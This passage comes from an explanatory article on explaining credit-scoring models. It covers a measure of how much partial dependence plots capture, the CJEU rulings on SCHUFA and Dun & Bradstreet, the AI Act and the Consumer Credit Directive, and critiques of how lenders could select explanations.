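One of the preprint's authors later helped to put a number on what a PDP leaves out. Szepannek and Lübke (2023), in *How much do we see?*, compare the model's prediction for each customer with the value on the PDP, and square the differences so that large ones count more. They then do the same with a flat line at the average prediction, which explains nothing:

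ϒ = 1 − E[(*f*(*X*) − PD(*X*))²] / E[(*f*(*X*) − mean prediction)²]

ϒ is 1 if the PDP matches every prediction and 0 if it does no better than the flat line. In the earlier invented example, the four predictions were 10%, 20%, 20% and 60%, with a mean of 27.5%. Their average squared distance from the mean is 368.75. The PDP for late payments has the values 15% and 40%, and the predictions' average squared distance from these values is 212.5. So ϒ is 1 − 212.5/368.75, or 0.42, and the plot leaves more than half of the variation in the predictions unexplained.

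Szepannek and Lübke applied the measure to a random forest fitted to 1,000 German loans with 20 variables. The best single variable, the status of the customer's bank account, had a ϒ of 0.221. Loan duration gave a plausible curve, with risk rising up to about four years, but its ϒ was only 0.077. The best pair, account status and duration, reached 0.304. It took nine variables to get past 0.8, which is too many to show in a plot.

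Plots that each have a low ϒ can still explain a model well together. If a model simply adds up twenty independent variables of equal weight, each plot has a ϒ of only 0.05, but the twenty plots together describe the model completely. Analysts normally look at all the plots, and if the variables are independent, they can add up the single values to see how much the plots explain together. The sum is 0.85 for the invented example, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.15. For the German loans the sum is about 0.61, which would leave some 39% of the variation to interactions. That is only a rough estimate, because variables in credit data are usually correlated. Szepannek and Lübke also measured ϒ on the same loans they had used to build the forest, and forests tend to memorise their training data, as the Polish one did. The plots might capture more on new customers.

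Even so, the plots an auditor would normally see leave out a large part of this model, whereas a scorecard's table shows the whole model. Bücker and colleagues cite an early version of the measure but do not report it for their HELOC models, where it would have directly tested whether the black boxes were as readable as the scorecard. An auditor also has to trust the data behind a plot, since *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, 2021) found that altered data can make a PDP misleading.

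## Do such explanations satisfy the law, and how have other researchers used the paper?

An auditor who distrusts a plot can ask the bank for the model and the data behind it, but a rejected applicant usually has only the explanation the lender sends. When Bücker and colleagues wrote the preprint, it was unclear whether EU law entitled applicants to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since held in two rulings on credit scores that they often are entitled to one, and has partly defined what it must contain.

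### When a score counts as a decision

The first ruling, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), involved SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after getting negative information about her from SCHUFA. OQ asked the company about her data. It told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its clients made the decisions.

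The case depended on whether calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low, so the score clearly had a significant effect. If a score plays such a "determining role", the agency makes an automated decision just by calculating it.

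Otherwise there would have been a gap in the law. The agency could have refused to explain the score on the grounds that it had made no decision, and the bank generally would not have had the information to explain it. The agency now has to explain the score, and it can score people this way only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court must check whether national law contains a valid exception.

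This is a problem for TAX4CS, which assumes that the bank can run the model it wants to explain. If a European bank's model relied as heavily on an outside rating as the boosted HELOC model did, the bank could tell applicants that this rating counted most against them. But it couldn't use SHAP or a ceteris paribus profile to find out why the rating was low, because both methods need access to the agency's model. If the rating largely determines the bank's decisions, the applicant can now ask the agency why it was low.

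The ruling applies to models of any complexity, so even a scorecard that a loan officer could add up by hand falls under Article 22 if the lender applies it automatically.

### What applicants are entitled to know

The second ruling came on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her credit standing as too low. She asked the firm for her score and received an excellent one, according to Langenbucher and Bauer's *Explaining Credit Scores*. The firm refused to explain further, citing trade secrets.

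According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), such a firm must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm believes that a full answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much she may see. The German privacy blog datenschutz-notizen quotes the judgment as requiring the information to be in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form".

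So Bücker and colleagues correctly assumed that applicants have a right to an explanation, although the CJEU derives it mainly from Article 15 of the GDPR, on access to one's data. They also used a suitable tool, the ceteris paribus profile. But they concluded from Article 22 that a bank must identify the applicant's most adverse characteristics, and a list of those is less useful than the profile.

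The invented model from earlier shows why. An applicant with late payments and high card use has a predicted default risk of 60%, and SHAP assigns 16.25 points to each problem. Suppose the lender refuses anyone above 30%. Removing either problem alone would lower the applicant's risk to 20%, and the lender would approve the loan. If the limit were 15%, the applicant would need to have neither problem. The list of adverse factors is the same in both cases because it doesn't include the limit. Langenbucher and Bauer point out that the Austrian customer also faced two automated decisions, the score and the operator's refusal, which probably followed from a preset minimum score. The refusal was not part of the proceedings.

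A list of adverse factors also leaves out the facts that helped the applicant and the records behind each factor. Someone whose file contains another person's late payments needs to see those records. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert wanted the firm to disclose the customer's personal data, the value it had assigned to her on each feature, how the model turned those values into a score, and the ranges within which different data would have received the same value. This list nearly describes a scorecard's table, and the boosted model has nothing comparable. But the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, and a scorecard's table might also fail the CJEU's test if the lender sent it without a plain-language explanation.

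National courts have asked for different things. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that courts in Amsterdam and Austria had been satisfied with the model's overall weights. In 2025 the Regional Court of Bayreuth went further, as Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, describe. It ordered a German credit bureau to disclose how much weight each piece of data had and what the score would have been without it. In the invented model, the answers for late payments would be:

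| Question | Calculation | Effect of late payments |
|---|---|---|
| How much do they contribute to the difference from the average prediction? (SHAP) | average over both orders | 16.25 points |
| What would the prediction be if the model did not know about them? (Bayreuth) | 60% falls to 40%, the average of 20% and 60% | 20 points |
| What would it be with a clean record? (the CJEU's suggestion) | 60% falls to 20% | 40 points |

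All three figures are correct. A bank that reports one of them without the question it answers will probably mislead the applicant.

### The AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and give lenders the information they need to interpret the results. Lenders will have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

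These duties apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Many reports still give the original date, August 2026. The Council of the EU gave the delay its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to its *Timeline*. The law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

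*Essential Services*, a European Commission page of examples, lists scores for consumer loans and mortgages as high-risk. It also lists scores that an agency calculates for someone else's decision, so the AI Act covers the situation in the SCHUFA case. A system used only to monitor loans after the bank has granted them is not high-risk. Neither is a tool that helps people fill in an application and shows how their answers may affect the chance of approval, as long as it plays no part in the assessment. A bank could therefore offer people something like a ceteris paribus profile before they apply without creating a second high-risk system.

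The AI Act may not cover traditional scorecards, because it is unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI. If it doesn't, a bank that replaces its scorecard with boosted trees takes on all these duties, while its GDPR obligations stay the same.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision, but only where no other EU law provides one. Górski argues that the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive provides one for credit scoring. Its Article 18(8) entitles consumers to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also give their own view and ask for a review. The directive requires member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

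The directive covers more decisions than Article 22 because the assessment only has to involve automated processing. A bank can't avoid it by having an employee sign off on each refusal. But the directive excludes loans secured on a home, such as the credit lines in FICO's data, so Article 86 may still matter for those.

### Do applicants also need a justification?

Górski, a researcher at the University of Warsaw, thinks that even a good technical explanation gives applicants too little. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to justify a verdict with reasons based on the facts and the law. Nobody expects the judge to describe the activity of their neurons, and the judge can't simply say that an expert witness decided the matter. Górski believes a bank that relies on a credit score should meet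 the same standard.

A justification would connect the facts of the case to the relevant legal and contractual provisions in an argument that the applicant can dispute. For someone with late payments, this might mean naming the missed instalments, the bank's lending rule, and the reason the bank is allowed to use such records. SHAP can show that a variable influenced the score, but not whether the bank was allowed to use it or whether relevant information is missing. The directive requires lenders to consider a consumer's income and expenses, but none of the 23 HELOC variables is income, and a chart of their contributions would not reveal this omission.

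Górski's evidence that ordinary people can't use technical explanations is weaker. In his earlier research, lawyers were unsure what to make of texts in which software had highlighted the passages that mattered most to its classification, and tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike what they normally work with. Neither result is strong evidence about whether a loan applicant could use the explanation that lower card debt would have led to approval.

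A persuasive justification also may not describe what the model did. Rudin's team made this objection to explanations of black boxes, and it applies even more to a text written to give good reasons. The CJEU asks for the procedure "actually applied". Górski suggests that a language model could draft the justification from the output of technical tools, supported by logical rules because such models can invent facts. Somebody would still need the technical explanation to check the draft against the credit model's calculation. Applicants therefore need both. Górski doesn't want to abolish technical explanations either, but he objects to lenders sending them to consumers unprocessed, which he calls a "regulatory fiction".

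### Who gets to choose the explanation?

Bauer and colleagues, writing for the Leibniz Institute for Financial Research SAFE in Frankfurt, are more worried about the lender's incentives. When several explanations are accurate, a lender may choose one that makes it look good.

With SHAP, the result depends on the group with which the method compares the applicant. In the invented model, a bank could compare the applicant only with others who have late payments. Their average risk is 40%, which leaves only 20 points to explain, and SHAP assigns all 20 to card use and none to late payments. Bauer and colleagues warn that a lender could hide the influence of gender in this way, deliberately or by accident. The stability check in iBreakDown, which Bücker and colleagues recommend, would not reveal the problem, because it varies the order of the variables and not the comparison group. Here every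 order gives the same result, so the misleading explanation would appear stable.

What-if explanations leave the lender even more choice. Bauer and colleagues describe a hypothetical applicant, Bob, who has a score of 640 and needs 700. He could reach 700 by raising his income from 40,000 to 60,000, cutting his credit use from 85% to 30%, or having fewer new accounts and a longer credit history. A lender might mention only the income, which makes the refusal look like Bob's responsibility, and leave out an alternative that would reveal illegal discrimination. Langenbucher and Bauer had already raised this problem in their comment on the Austrian ruling. Without access to the model, neither the customer nor an outside observer can easily discover what the lender left out.

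LIME builds a second model to explain the first, but ceteris paribus profiles show the original model's predictions for changed data. Bauer and colleagues are therefore wrong when they write at one point that all explanation methods build a second model. A lender can show a misleading selection of the predictions in a profile, but each is what the original model would produce for that data.

They propose an independent intermediary that would hold the lenders' models and training data. Applicants would receive a report with the main factors and some what-if examples. Supervisors would receive a report on the whole model, including its performance for different demographic groups, a comparison that TAX4CS lacks. The intermediary would also help courts, which often lack the expertise to judge whether an explanation is adequate, and whose powers vary. In Austria, the data protection authority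 can examine trade secrets without showing them to the other side. In Germany, Bauer and colleagues say, customers have to go to the civil courts, which can protect secrets from third parties but not from the opposing party.

The proposal is still a sketch, with no cost estimate. An intermediary would remove the lender's conflict of interest, but it would still use the same methods and have to choose a comparison group. Storing many lenders' models and customer data in one place would create a serious security risk, and Bauer and colleagues propose extensive safeguards against it. They also expect some borrowers to benefit more than others. People with good financial knowledge could improve the variables that affect their scores without becoming safer borrowers, while those who don't understand the report might stop applying for credit.

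### Explanations for finding faults

The best defence of Bücker and colleagues is that most of their framework was not meant for applicants. Developers and auditors can run the model themselves, choose their own comparison groups and repeat a test when a result looks odd. They can also learn from an explanation that doesn't justify a decision. For example, the boosted model's PDP for the risk rating gave no good reason for refusing anyone, but it showed that the model broke FICO's rules.

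Biecek later made a similar argument with the machine-learning researcher Wojciech Samek in *Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024). They distinguish explanations that serve users and human values from explanations that help researchers examine and validate models. They argue that the second kind has received too little attention, although it can uncover faults and help people learn from a model that works well. Górski accepts that engineers can use these tools to look for errors and bias. Bauer and colleagues mention an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, a flaw its developers could not have noticed from its accuracy alone. They add that explanations can also mislead developers. If two methods identify different variables as the cause, a team may spend its time correcting a fault that exists only in the explanation.

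This reply supports the framework better than it supports the preprint's main claim. Bücker and colleagues wanted complex models to be about as interpretable as a scorecard for everyone involved, including the applicant, and a tool that helps a developer examine a model doesn't achieve that.

### Citations and adoption

Melsom, Vennerød and colleagues, in their study of a Norwegian bank, cite the paper for the claim that regulation holds back machine learning in credit scoring. That claim is the paper's starting point, so citing it does not test the framework, TAX4CS. Szepannek and Lübke build on the framework with a measure of how much of a model a PDP captures, which lets an auditor check one of the framework's main tools. But Szepannek also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so this is not independent evidence that others find the framework useful. Neither Górski nor Bauer and colleagues cite the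 paper, although both discuss the same methods and groups of users.

No bank or regulator appears to have said publicly that it uses TAX4CS. SCHUFA's current practice is similar in that it gives different audiences different amounts of detail. According to Bauer and colleagues, SCHUFA uses only logistic regression and boosted trees, offers consumers simplified explanations in an app, and discloses full details only to data protection authorities. They attribute this to the risk of having to reveal more in a German civil court.
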